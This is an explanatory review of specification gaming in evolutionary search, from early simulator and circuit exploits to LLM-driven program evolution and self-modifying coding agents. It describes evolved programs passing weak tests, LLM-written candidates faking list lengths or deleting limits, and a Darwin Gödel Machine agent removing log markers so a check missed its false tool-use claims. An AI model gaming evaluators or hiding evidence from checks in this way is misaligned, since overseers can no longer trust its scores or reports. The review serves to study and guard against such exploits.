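In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brake that stops aircraft on a carrier. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The programs had to stop the aircraft quickly but smoothly, and they scored higher for putting less stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs applied a force so large that the number representing it overflowed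 the memory set aside for it and rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated no stress and gave a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues don't record how Feldt repaired the simulator, though a check for overflow would be the obvious way.

*EC surprising us again* (2026), a March blog post about evolutionary computation (EC) from a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba, describes a recent fault of this kind. A student ran a standard genetic algorithm on a simple soft-robot task and sent the supervisor a graph of the best score in each generation. The supervisor, who knew the task was tricky, asked for a video, which showed the best robot flying away. The score had risen and then levelled off as it would in a healthy run, so a score curve alone can fail to reveal an exploit. The post attributes the robot's flight to a bug in the physics simulation but gives no details or fix.

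### Constraints that nobody wrote down

In other cases, the score left out a requirement that seemed too obvious to mention. Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolution to design a system of lenses. Another optimisation method had already produced two families of designs that looked like the best possible, and the evolved design beat them by a factor of two. It met the formal specification, but the specification set no limit on thickness, and one of the lenses was over 20 metres thick.

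William Punch worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. The genetic algorithm scored each arrangement by its energy, calculated with the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms, which they had vetted thoroughly. It found very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point. The physicists' checks had presumably missed this because a physicist wouldn't consider such an arrangement. They patched the model to forbid it, but the next run reached very low energies by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

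In an example from geophysics, Marc Schoenauer wanted to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. He scored each candidate layout with a standard geological criterion for how well the waves align. The evolved layouts scored very highly, which delighted the experimenters until an expert saw that they were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data could accept. Lehman and colleagues explain all three cases in the same way: the fitness function left out knowledge that experts use without stating it.

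### Patterns in the test and weak opponents

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied how neural networks can learn new things without losing what they already know. They wanted simulated agents to learn during their lifetimes which objects are edible, so they rewarded agents for eating food and punished them for eating poison. They chose the edible objects at random in each generation so that evolution could not build the answer into the network.

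The best networks had almost no connections and used little of what the agents sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so an agent only needed to refuse the next object after food and eat the next one after poison. The experimenters had randomised which objects were edible but not the order in which food and poison appeared, and randomising the order solved the problem.

Evolved programs can also exploit flaws in their opponents. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output format allowed it to name squares at enormous distances. The contest was meant to reward good play, but it counted wins. The network came to open with a move extremely far away, which won many games because the other programs enlarged their stored boards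 to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

Lehman and colleagues don't mention a fix, but a limit on how far away a program could move would have been enough. The trick also depended on how the rivals stored the board. The far-off move would have wasted a turn against a program that kept only a list of occupied squares.

### Circuits on real hardware

Testing candidates on physical equipment removes the simulator and its bugs. But it also makes everything else in the room part of the test.

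Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 of the chip's cells. Thompson provided no clock and no external timing parts, although each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds and the tones have periods of 0.1 and 1 milliseconds. A string of 1,800 bits set the connections, and a population of 50 such strings evolved for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The score was

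$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|,$$

where $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over one half-second burst, $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of five bursts at each frequency, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. Thompson shuffled the ten bursts anew for every test, so a circuit that merely alternated its output could not do well in the way that Ellefsen's networks did.

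Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ to counter an exploit. A useless circuit that copies its input to its output should score zero, since both tones are high half the time. But the measuring equipment read the two tones slightly differently, by about 0.7 per cent to judge from the constants. When Thompson set $k_1$ and $k_2$ equal, this difference trapped the search among circuits that only copied their input. He then adjusted the constants so that copying scored exactly zero.

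The final circuit did the task perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope, and it needed only 32 cells. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet holding them at a fixed value made the circuit worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

Thompson's famous circuit was less fragile than later retellings suggest. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson reported that it worked over the whole range of about 10°C that occurred during evolution and became unreliable at 23.5°C and 43°C. When he moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more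 generations restored perfect performance. He thought that a different chip might well cause trouble, but he did not try one in this experiment.

Whether the circuit contains a fitness exploit depends on the goal. It did the intended task where Thompson tested it, and Lehman and colleagues list it among the solutions that exceeded expectations. But for an engineer who wants a design for mass production, any part of the score that came from one patch of silicon is error. To make the score reflect that goal, Thompson planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

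Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report a clearer exploit. They describe an experiment in which Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, at 25 kHz from ten transistors and without capacitors. Early attempts that rewarded only oscillation got nowhere, because transistors rarely oscillate by chance. He therefore gave credit for any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. The score was

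$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest of 20 readings, and $k$ a constant. At or below 60 Hz only $a$ counted, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains could not pass for an oscillator.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well but did not oscillate stably when Layzell examined them. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals stayed steady for the 2 milliseconds that the readings took. Layzell had excluded mains hum but had not thought of radio signals. Bird and Layzell give no fix, and they present the radio as their main result because the circuit had acquired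 a sensor that nobody designed. They argue that acquiring a sensor this way is practically impossible in simulation, where the programmer must decide in advance which signals exist.

Even circuits that worked could depend on their surroundings. Some successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, some circuits failed without the oscilloscope Layzell used to observe them, because its input gave the current a path to ground.

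### How common are such exploits?

These stories show that exploits occur with many kinds of candidates and scores, from block creatures to transistor circuits, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection from the stories people sent in, and people send in stories they think are worth telling. Many of the cases are documented in scientific papers, but Lehman and colleagues cite none for the carbon atoms, so that case rests on Punch's recollection.

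Lehman and colleagues claim that a gap between what people meant to select and what they actually selected is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". They were in a good position to guess, as practitioners with 90 submissions to draw on. But the claim only compares kinds of surprise, so it could be true whether exploits occur in half of all runs or in one out of a hundred.

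The collection probably also misses cases. Researchers say they usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish only the final, successful experiment. Exploits that nobody notices are missing too. People noticed most of the known ones because the score was too good, as with Feldt's brake, or because the behaviour looked absurd on video. An exploit that raises the score by 5 per cent in a problem with nothing to watch would look like ordinary progress. The Tsukuba post raises the same worry about problems that are harder to inspect than virtual robots.

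Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised, and note that it would rely on self-reports. It would also miss exploits that nobody noticed. A proper estimate of how common exploits are would need a set of projects chosen before anyone knows the results, with every run logged, including the abandoned ones. The designers would have to write down what they want before seeing any candidates, and someone would have to check each winner with a held-out test or by watching it. Layzell's experiment comes closest to this because Bird and Layzell give the total number of runs and the number of successes, but they say only that "some" circuits were radios.

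### Failure or discovery?

The physicists asked Punch's team why the genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked why the physics model had not ruled that case out. Both sides had a point, and the same disagreement arises over all of these examples.

On one view, these exploits are failures of specification. The algorithm maximised the score it was given, but the designer had asked for the wrong thing. It is then up to the designer to fix the problem, and Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to look for loopholes as an adversary would and to watch their simulated solutions regularly. On another view, the runs were useful because they exposed faults that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which is why Lehman and colleagues call their second category of exploits "unintended debugging". Feldt's overflow is their best example, because it led him to propose using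 evolution to test software, and his papers became important early works in what is now called search-based software engineering.

Evolution can also reveal a bug without exploiting it. In 1996, David Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target when the search suddenly began taking five times as long. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers reached the target anyway, by whipping the elbow around so that the whole robot turned.

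Designers learn about a bug from a true exploit only if somebody looks at the evolved behavior. The Tsukuba robot would have remained a good result on a graph if the supervisor had not asked for the video. Finding bugs through exploits may also be more trouble than it is worth, as the physicists evidently decided after the second bug. Sims found this way of debugging a simulator amusing but not necessarily practical.

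Selection on the ordinary score has two further weaknesses as a way to find bugs. The highest-scoring exploit tends to take over the population, so a run may reveal one fault and leave the others for the next run, as Krcah and the physicists found. Selection also hides errors that lower scores, because it removes the candidates they affect. If a simulator wrongly made legs slip, legs would fail to evolve, and no strange creature would appear to reveal the fault. The designer might conclude that legs were a poor way to move.

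## How do evolved programs pass their tests without solving the problem?

Evolved programs have scored well by exploiting gaps in their test inputs and in the code that checks their outputs. The evaluator can try only some of the possible inputs, and somebody has to write the code that decides which outputs are right. Evolving a program still looks safer than evolving a simulated robot or a transistor circuit, because the evaluator can run the program and compare its output with the right answer, often with no physics to get wrong.

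### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Claire Le Goues and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses genetic programming to fix bugs. A user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the others check that what already works still does. GenProg makes variants by deleting statements and by copying or swapping statements from elsewhere in the same program. The more tests a variant passes, the more offspring it is likely to have.

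Lehman and colleagues recount that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried using GenProg to repair a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The researchers had assumed that a sorting program returns the same numbers it receives.

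In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the test function gave a perfect score when it had nothing to compare. Most exploits have to spread through a population by inheritance, but this one removed files used to score other candidates, so they got perfect scores too. Selection can't favour better programs when every candidate has the same score.

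A third project limited the processor time a program could use, to stop programs that never finish. It evolved programs that slept forever, which stayed within the limit because a sleeping program does no computing. Lehman and colleagues say that in all these cases, changing the fitness function or forbidding the behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs.

A patch that removes a feature is harder to notice than an empty list. In 2012, GenProg's developers reported repairing 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs for about $8 each. In 2015, Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined these patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They reran the patched programs on the original test inputs, this time checking the outputs properly, and then judged whether the patches that passed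 really fixed the bugs.

For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches produced the right output even on the original tests. They passed because some of the test scripts checked only a program's exit code, a number that shows whether it finished normally, and not its output. The other 18 bugs had patches that produced the right output on those tests, but only 2 of these bugs had a correct patch. For the remaining 16, the tests covered too little.

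Most of the patches that passed amounted to deleting functionality. Deleting the code that a failing test exercises can make that test pass, and the other tests will still pass if none of them needs that code. To show how little evolution had contributed, Qi and his co-authors built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It correctly fixed at least as many bugs as GenProg.

Le Goues also co-wrote *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, a 2015 study that judged repairs of students' programs using tests held out from the repair process. It found that patches often failed these tests, and that patches were better when the tests used for the repair covered more of the program.

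### Language models as the source of variation

GenProg rearranges statements without analyzing what they do. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, uses a language model to write the changes instead. A person writes a program and marks one function for evolution, and the model writes new versions of that function from a few earlier ones. FunSearch keeps the good versions in separate populations, called islands, so that one early success cannot take over all of them.

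FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points, no three on a line, in a grid with three positions per side. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set with 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. A computer can check such a claim completely because 512 points form only about 22 million triples.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) extends the method from single functions to larger pieces of code. According to Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. AlphaEvolve also keeps its programs on islands, and it combines the islands with MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity search that keeps the best program in each cell of a grid of program features. OpenEvolve is an open-source system with the same design.

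*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains the division of labour with a circle-packing problem. The evolving function proposes the centres of the circles, and a fixed checker computes the radius. If the circles are all the same size and must fit in a square with sides of length 1, the largest radius that centres $c_i = (x_i, y_i)$ allow is

$$r = \min\Bigl(\min_i\{x_i,\ 1-x_i,\ y_i,\ 1-y_i\},\ \ \tfrac12\min_{i<j}\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert\Bigr).$$

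The first part keeps every circle inside the square, and the second stops circles from overlapping. The candidate supplies only the centres, and the checker computes the score from them. If the checker is correct and the candidate can't interfere with it, a better score means a better packing.

A language model can exploit a gap in the checker in ways that random mutation cannot. If an exploit needs several changes that raise the score only together, selection can't build it up in stages, but a model that has learned the trick from existing code can write them all in one edit. The model may also have the simulator's code in its prompt, according to *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Language models also make ordinary mistakes, and selection favors any that happen to raise the score, just as it favors known tricks.

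### What the evaluators failed to check

Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them said that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". AlphaEvolve evolves Python programs, and in Python `len(x)` gets the length from a method defined by the class of `x`. A candidate program can therefore return an object that behaves like a list of ten items but has a reported length of 1,000. An unmodified evaluator that rewards long lists will then give the candidate a high score.

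This exploit seems to draw on knowledge of the programming language. The new kind of list, the false length and the code that returns the list are useless separately, so random changes would be very unlikely to produce all three together. The study reports only the user's description, so it is unclear which problem the list was for and how the model came to propose it.

Bäuerle and colleagues call such reward hacking a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve experiments, though they don't count the cases. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Before each experiment, a language model checked the set-up for known loopholes and caught some, but new ones still appeared during the runs.

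A case from 2026 looks more like a mistake. When a language model reads a long text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token (a word or part of one). This store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model, so engineers look for rules that discard the less important tokens. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve such rules. Each candidate rule received a budget of $k$ tokens and returned the positions of the tokens to keep. Its score depended on how well a language model then answered questions about the text.

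Two runs reported scores of 95.6, almost the same as without compression, because the candidates had kept every token. Their code called a standard function that reorders all the positions so that the top $k$ come last, but it omitted the slice `[-k:]`, which would have selected only those $k$. The candidates therefore returned the whole list, and the evaluator never compared its length with the budget.

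Poudel and colleagues repaired both candidates and added the missing check. In a test that discarded 88 per cent of the cache, the candidates then scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 70.6 for the best existing method the team tested and 84.6 for the team's own published rule.

The same omission recurred in a later run, in a function the researchers had marked as off limits. OpenEvolve's editing code didn't enforce the marks, and its prompt to the model didn't mention them. The exploit appeared after 1,264 rounds and replaced a good program from round 1,073, which had scored 90.7 with the same three signals as the published rule. Poudel and colleagues reported the earlier program instead.

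The listing in their paper labels the missing instruction a bug, and leaving out five characters is an easy mistake. The model that wrote the edits was also fairly small and, in the later run, worked without step-by-step reasoning. It need not have known that dropping the instruction would fool the evaluator. One faulty edit was enough, because selection then ranked the resulting program above every program without the bug.

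Cheng and colleagues ran LLM-driven evolutionary search on ten problems from research on computer systems. In one of them, Prism, the task is to find a good way to place language models on graphics processors (GPUs) with limited memory. The LLM writing the programs could rewrite the whole file, and it deleted the variable that held the memory limit. This would normally have crashed the program, because Python raises an exception when code refers to a missing variable, but the new program also caught the exception and kept running without the limit.

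Their other examples are more like the empty list. In Cloudcast, the task is to find the cheapest way to send data to several cloud providers, and one candidate cut the cost by 90 per cent by not sending some of the data. A third problem involves models made of many parts, called experts, whose work should be spread evenly over GPUs. One candidate achieved a good balance by giving 97 per cent of the experts no weight. Cheng and colleagues observed that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model writing the programs could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits.

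Evaluators that measure speed also have to check that the fast program still does its work. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which used LLM-driven evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia GPUs. Sakana claimed that many kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Users soon tested some of them and found that one kernel, advertised as about 150 times faster, was slower than the standard code.

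Sakana then said that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let kernels avoid the correctness check. Users suspected that a kernel could reuse memory that still held the standard version's answer, and so appear correct without computing it. The company made its evaluation stricter and said it would revise its paper and results.

Evolved programs can also exploit the tests for mathematical problems, even though the problems are stated exactly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, describes a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. Some verifiers could be exploited because they checked a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, only at separate points. Other exploits took advantage of unreliable answers from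 cheap language models.

To see how a set of points leaks, suppose a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Take any function that passes and subtract

$$c\,\sin^2(100\pi x).$$

This term is zero at every tested point, so the checker detects no difference. It lowers the function by $c$ halfway between the points and by $c/2$ on average. If the score rewards a low average, a candidate can improve its score without limit by raising $c$. A finer grid would detect this wave but could still miss a faster one.

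### How often does it happen?

Researchers can estimate how common exploits are by logging every run of a search, but not from the collected stories about simulation and hardware.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five problems. They made 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. In one problem, a program has to order database transactions so that they finish quickly, and its score is

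$$\frac{10^6}{1+\text{total time}}.$$

Each test had three workloads of 100 transactions. The best schedule that covered all 300 took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program took 46 units and scored 21,277, because it scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297. The evaluator's validity check looked only for repeated or invalid entries, not for missing transactions. The sorting tests hadn't checked for missing items either.

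Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this exploit, so a researcher would have had a 5 per cent chance of seeing it in one run and about a 15 per cent chance in three. Even when nobody notices the exploit, it can distort averages. AdaEvolve came first on this problem in the comparison of single runs, with an average of 4,766 against 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

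Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, then audited the winning programs from these 600 runs, mostly by running them again:

| Problem | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | False prices for the data transfer | 2 of 113 |
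| Prism | 2 per cent of requests served | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The rates run from zero to 18 per cent, and they depend far more on the evaluator than on anything else in the table. The evaluators for the two geometry problems check the submitted points directly, as in the circle-packing example. (The Heilbronn problem asks for points in a triangle, placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.) Cloudcast's simulator takes the prices of network links from the candidate's plan instead of from the network data, so a working program can report a false cost. Rerunning the program gives the same false cost.

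The audit probably gives a lower bound, because it finds only the faults that somebody thought to check for. The rates also change with the language model. When the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5-mini, none of the 118 winning transaction schedulers they checked left anything out, though three Cloudcast winners still misstated their prices.

Once a run finds an exploit, the exploit can spread through much of the population. In the worst run on transaction scheduling, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score that exploit produced. Agreement among the top programs was therefore not evidence that they had solved the problem.

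### Is the improvement due to evolution?

Even when a program solves the problem, its score can be wrongly credited to evolution. A language model can write good programs without evolution, so a fair comparison is best-of-$n$ sampling from the same model, given only the problem description.

The usual comparison allows both methods the same number of programs, which gives evolution far more computing. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and several others, so one new program costs 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in Oved and colleagues' runs. A program written from the description alone costs 4,000 to 6,000. They therefore compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, after removing the exploits they had found:

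| Language model | Problem | Evolution's lead over sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Heilbronn | 23 to 28% |
| GPT-5-mini | The other four | −1 to 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heilbronn | 17 to 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Circle packing | 1 to 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cloudcast | 53 to 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transaction scheduling | 15 to 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prism | 6 to 15% |

With GPT-5-mini, evolution led by 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and problem. According to the paper's abstract, the advantage "largely vanishes", but the results for Gemini don't fit that summary well. On Cloudcast, evolution gained almost nothing with one model and more than half with another, so its value depends on the model as well as the problem. All three models are small, cheap ones from 2025.

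Counting tokens instead of programs also changed the results less than the paper's title suggests. With GPT-5-mini, it lowered the average lead from about 9 per cent to 7, and 11 of the 15 leads were already within 5 per cent when both methods had the same number of programs. Removing the exploit made a much larger difference. AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler had beaten sampling by a factor of 5.06, but it won by a factor of only 1.02 once it had to schedule every transaction.

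Oved and colleagues point out that the comparison favours sampling in one respect. The comparison ends when the sampled programs run out, but by then evolution has used only about a fifth of its logged programs and its scores are still rising. A percentage lead is also a rough measure of value. Adding a constant to every score would shrink all the leads without changing any program, and a mathematician trying to break a record may care a great deal about a 1 per cent improvement.

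Comparing methods by a single run each, which is common in this field, can't show which method is best either. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, EvoX ranked last on Cloudcast in a comparison of single runs and first in a comparison of the best of 40 runs.

### What changes during a run?

Scores give little information about how a program improved. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected the full histories of 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. It covers four search systems, five language models and 16 problems, and contains 10,672 different programs.

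The most common kind of edit changed numerical settings rather than the method. To find out how much these settings mattered, the researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their settings, using up to 24 tests per program. They used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses which settings to try next based on earlier results. The tuned program matched or beat the final winner of the same run in 13 of 15 comparisons. In one Heilbronn run, evolution had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning an earlier program from that run raised its score to 0.886.

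Evolution still contributed, because it produced the programs that the researchers tuned. But the later rounds on these problems seem to have been mostly an inefficient way of adjusting numbers. Rarer edits, such as bringing in an outside software library or changing the overall design, were the most likely to raise a score.

In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines that the model added were also identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Half of these lines came back within about five rounds.

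Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 programs that had each been the best so far in their run, and gave a language model the prompt for each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the typical new program reached 76 per cent of the original score. Rerunning the prompt could therefore recover much of each breakthrough, and the rest depended on which program the model happened to write.

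Sometimes the good idea comes from the people who set up the search. The cache rule that Poudel and colleagues published scores about 91.4 on their main test, but the starting program already scored about 91.2. Evolution changed the weights on the program's three signals from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. Earlier searches had stalled, so the researchers had reviewed the literature and then chosen these signals. In five runs of 500 rounds each from an older starting program, evolution never used any of the three. Poudel and colleagues therefore credit the whole process, including their own redesigns, rather than the final run.

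The idea can also come from the model's training data. When Cheng and colleagues started OpenEvolve from a random transaction scheduler, it arrived at a policy that matched the best published one. They think the paper that introduced that policy was probably in the training data. In a version of the problem with no known solution, OpenEvolve found a scheduler that cut the total time by 60 per cent compared with the published policy, and memory is a less likely explanation for that result. In its published outline, the scheduler keeps inserting transactions until none remain, so it doesn't seem to have saved time by leaving any out.

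A program can also be new and honestly scored, yet fit only the test cases used during the search. Ten of the EvoTrace problems come from programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, which ranks entries on private tests hidden from contestants. Pelleriti and colleagues evolved programs on the public tests, then scored each new best program on the private ones. For two of the four search systems, the programs overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose during the run, but its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 on the same problem.

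## What changes when the evolved candidates are AI agents?

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold. The scaffold, which some papers call a harness, is the set of prompts, tools and control code that lets the model act on a computer. Evolution usually rewrites the scaffold, which is ordinary code and text, and leaves the model unchanged. The fitness score comes from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that the agent attempts and the evaluator marks.

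AlphaEvolve's candidates solve a problem, and a separate, fixed system writes the next ones. An evolved coding agent can write its own offspring and may have command-line access during evaluation. Exploits also last longer. Dong and colleagues call a system self-evolving only if later versions inherit the changes it accepts, so a trick that raised one benchmark score can end up in an agent that does other work.

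### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a real agent, because a tool that helps one model may hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark test.

The system starts with one simple coding agent that has tools for running shell commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The evaluator then tries the new agent on ten coding tasks and gives more tasks to agents that look promising. Any agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if its score is low. The agents cannot change the archive or the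 rule for choosing parents.

Over 80 rounds of one new agent each, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark that requires changes to real Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The underlying models stayed the same, so the gains came from the scaffold. The system did worse when the original agent wrote all the offspring, and when each new agent had to build on the latest one.

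Benchmark scores also guided the choice of parents, so some of the gain may come from fitting the benchmark tasks. But Zhang and colleagues report that the evolved features helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks, which fitting alone would not explain.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has. A simple version of this rule gives each agent the weight

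$$w = \frac{\text{score}}{1+\text{number of children}}.$$

An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four children then gets a weight of 10, while one that scores 20 per cent and has none gets 20. The rule slows the spread of an exploit compared with tournament selection but doesn't stop it, because only an agent's own children count against it. A child that inherits the exploit has the same high score and starts without a penalty.

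Suppose an archive holds ten ordinary agents and one with an exploit that doubles its score, and that every child scores the same as its parent. By a rough estimate that ignores luck, about 40 per cent of the archive has the exploit after 80 more rounds. If the exploit multiplies the score by five, the share is about three-quarters. The archive never discards an agent, so agents with the exploit can still become parents even if their lineage does badly for a while.

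One descendant did raise its score by defeating a check. In a separate experiment, the researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. The check detected these claims using markers in the agent's log. The descendant removed the markers, against its instructions, so the check no longer detected the false claims even though the problem remained. As with the false prices in Cloudcast, the evaluator relied on a record that the candidate could alter.

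Exploits of this kind also undermine an assumption behind the design. Zhang and colleagues expect an agent that is better at coding tasks to be better at improving its own code. But an agent that scores well by defeating a check gets more chances to write offspring without being any better at writing them.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates each agent partly by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This may help identify agents whose improvements come later. It would not eliminate a heritable exploit, because the descendants would score well by using the same exploit.

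### A perfect score on the search tasks

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, evolved scaffolds for agents that write secure code. In each task of their main benchmark, SecRepoBench, code is missing from a real C or C++ project and the agent must fill the gap. The result must pass the project's tests and withstand a known attack. With the un-evolved scaffold, the agent's code did both on 46.7 per cent of the 30 tasks used for the search.

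One variant of Yu and colleagues' method scored 100 per cent on working code, on security and on the two together. In this variant, unlike a more successful one, the language model that rewrote the scaffold could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any new scaffold that did not lower the share of working code. When Yu and colleagues read the records of the winning agent's work, they found that its code was not secure. They give no held-out scores for this variant, but they say that none of its security carried over to other tasks.

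They do not explain how insecure code withstood every attack. It may have blocked only the attacks in the test. Each attack is a particular input that triggers a fault, so code that rejects that input can pass even if a slightly different input still triggers the fault. Checking a function only at separate points has the same weakness.

Yu and colleagues blame the variant's acceptance rule because it used scores from the search tasks, which the model was trying to improve on. But their standard method also uses search-task scores to accept scaffolds, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The variant's rule also ignored security, so it could not have raised the security score to 100 by itself. Most of that rise probably came from the edits, because the model that wrote them had read the error output and could tailor them to the test. But the variant changed both the feedback and the acceptance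 rule, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The same study compared several methods on held-out tasks. Half of these had types of crash that also appeared in the search tasks, and the other half had new types. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the code withstood the attack:

| Scaffold | Search tasks | Held-out, familiar crashes | Held-out, new crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
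| Un-evolved | 56.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Meta-Harness, scored on working code only | 60.0 | 60.0 | 43.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 76.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Harmony Harness | 93.3 | 93.3 | 66.7 |
| Variant with raw error output | 100 | No figure | No figure |

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves scaffolds as Meta-Harness does, raised its security score by 20 points on the search tasks but did not improve it on either held-out set. Each set has only 30 tasks, so one task is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little. A 20-point gain, however, is six tasks.

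The evolved code helps to explain why the gain disappeared. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's descendants had written the pattern of answers to the search tasks into their scaffolds. One assumed that every task involved reading past the end of a block of memory while decoding text. Another had a list of fixes that assumed the program was always writing past the end, and a third always looked for one particular mistake in reserving memory. Each assumption was right often enough on the search tasks for the scaffold to survive, but an agent facing an unfamiliar fault would start with the wrong diagnosis.

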